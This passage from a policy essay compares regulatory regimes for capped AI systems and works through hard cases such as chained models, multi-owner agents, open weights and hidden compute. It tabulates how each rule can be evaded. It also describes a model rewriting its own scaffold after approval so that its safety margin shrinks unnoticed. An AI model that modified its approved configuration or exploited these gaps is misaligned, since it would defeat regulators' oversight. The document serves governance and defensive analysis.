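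Extra safety research may not need to come at the expense of capabilities research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a regulator that limits both how much service customers lose and how long any capability can be delayed. Taking the compute for safety research from customers, mostly early on, cut the modelled chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% when the initial danger was lower. That came within one percentage point of the best rule Gan tested that also cut capabilities research. The result depends on the model's assumptions and limits, but it suggests that what companies do with the compute may matter as much as how far they slow down.

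### Six hard cases

The margin rule works for 10,000 copies of one capped model only if the regulator has allowed for that many attempts. If the copies have a reliable checker, each may need a success rate below 0.007% on a dangerous task, as calculated earlier. A configuration rule forbids 10,000 agents if testers approved only 20. Aguirre's speed limit allows them, though a much lower limit would not. A permission rule also allows them, unless starting new agents needs approval. A research rule counts the copies only if a developer uses them to improve AI, so a customer could rent all 10,000, which the developer would record as serving customers.

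Suppose next that a hobbyist writes a script that passes answers from one vendor's model to another's. The margin must cover the best mixture of models, which neither vendor has tested. A configuration rule forbids the untested pair, but nobody would notice the violation, because each vendor receives only ordinary requests. If each vendor used 6 × 10²⁶ operations for training, Aguirre's method would count 1.2 × 10²⁷ operations toward the second model's output, so a few lines of code would break a limit that both vendors obey. If the hobbyist substantially rewrote the first answer by hand, the count would restart at that point. A permission rule covers the vendors' tools but not those on the hobbyist's own computer, and a research rule doesn't cover the hobbyist at all.

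The margin rule is hard to apply to a capped model that calls a specialised solver, because a good solver can raise a system's success rate many times over, as the protein-structure predictor did in the earlier example. The configuration rule works better, since testers can include the solver, although each new solver needs a new test. A permission rule can keep the most dangerous solvers off the list or reserve them for trusted laboratories. The running-compute rule rarely helps, because a solver may need very little computation. The research rule may not help either, because Westover and Sheffield's definition of capabilities work excludes some narrow product development.

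No rule works well for agents that belong to many owners and trade work without a common operator. The margin rule still applies to each model. A configuration rule has no single configuration to approve, since the membership might change every minute. Each owner can stay below a limit on running compute even if their combined total exceeds it. Aguirre's count would include all their contributions, but no single owner has the records. If the agents meet in a marketplace, a permission rule could apply to it. A research rule would hardly affect them. Aguirre also proposes joint liability, which would make everyone responsible for a harmful product liable and divide the cost among them. This would give each owner a reason to find out whom its agents deal with.

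Sometimes the model changes the system after approval by writing itself a better scaffold, which shrinks the margin without anyone breaking a rule. A configuration rule cancels the approval only if someone notices the change, so it should require the host to lock the approved software and record every change. The new scaffold may use no more computation than the old one, in which case a running-compute rule wouldn't limit it. A permission rule works best here, because a system with a better scaffold still can't move money if the host has given it no way to do so. If a developer runs the search for better scaffolds, the research rule should count the compute used, but the amount may be too small to matter.

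Finally, a team of human experts may use capped models for advice. Regulators would usually want to allow this, because helping skilled people is a main reason to have the models. But people can supply whatever the system lacks, including permission to act. Testers would need trials with human teams to measure what the people and models can do together. Aguirre's count restarts whenever a person significantly changes the work, so a project could continue for years. Someone who only clicks "approve" on each step shouldn't restart the count, although an auditor may struggle to tell that person from an expert who agrees with the model. A research rule would apply only if the team worked for an AI developer on improving AI.

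### Comparing and combining the rules

| Rule | What auditors can measure | Whom it binds | Easiest way round it | Useful work it blocks | With a better scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | The model's score, but not its future headroom | Developers | Find more headroom than the margin covers | Harmless uses of models that score just above the cap | The margin shrinks |
| Configuration | The score of a tested system | Operators, and vendors that host models | Change the system quietly, or split one task into many | Updates and new tools that await a test | The approval lapses, if anyone notices |
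| Running-compute | Chips and their speed | Data centres and large operators | Divide the work among operators, or hide chips | Large searches and possibly popular services | The same compute achieves more |
| Permission | Tools and access rights | Hosts and operators | Have a person carry out the forbidden step | Agents that act without waiting for approval | The limits on action mostly hold |
| Research | Shares of computing power, with some error | Frontier developers | Use outside compute, or relabel research | Much AI research, including some that also helps safety | Little effect on operators |

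The main argument for combining the rules is that they fail in different cases. A regulator might allow any use of models that score up to 59, including open release. Models between 59 and 78 could be restricted to hosts that control the scaffold and permit only tested configurations. Operators with enough chips to run thousands of agents would have to report them, and permissions for the most dangerous tools would be restricted everywhere. A system would then have to get past several rules before it could do serious harm.

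Some writers on pacing (deliberately controlling the speed of AI development) also favour combining several measures. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) thinks limits on inputs such as compute are fairly easy to game. Leicht would combine them in sequence with safety standards that developers must meet before going further, and with a limit on how much progress they may make at a time. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) would combine a cap on research compute, which slows progress immediately, with a delay before developers can use new models for AI research, which helps more in the long run. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants legislation to include risk assessments, testing, independent evaluators inside companies and a speed limit on AI that improves itself, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario’s Second Pacing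 the Frontier Essay*.

Combining rules helps less if the same evasion works against several of them. If three rules each missed 30% of dangerous systems, and their failures were independent, only 2.7% of those systems would get past all three. But a hidden data centre could escape the limits on configurations, on the compute used to run systems, and on research all at once. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that hidden compute can get around nearly every form of pacing. Auditors must therefore check that the known chips do what the company reports and that no others exist. An inventory of chips is a better first step than another rule about how people may use them.

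### When the weights are public

Some critics would argue that no rule for systems can work once a capable model's weights are public, because rules on configuration and permissions then work only if the people they are meant to restrain choose to follow them. Aguirre partly agrees, arguing that open models should get no exemption from safety rules. He says assessors should assume that people will remove any safeguard they can, and that closed models will spread unless their owners can keep them very secure.

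This is largely right about small systems. No practical inspection can reach a hobbyist who runs an open model on a home computer. *Small models, big threats* (2026), a study of the dangers of models that need little computation, points out that many proposed rules focus on compute. For small systems, the main protection is to cap the model before release, with a margin wide enough to allow for years of improvements by strangers. Controls outside the AI, such as checks by companies that sell biological materials, can still help.

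The argument is too strong for large systems. On the earlier assumptions, running 10,000 copies takes around 100 B200 chips at full efficiency, and probably many more in practice. A criminal would have to buy or rent those chips, and a regulator can trace the purchase or rental whether or not the weights are public. But if the computation needed for the same performance kept falling by a factor of 2.5 a year, then after five years about one chip could do the work that takes 100 today.
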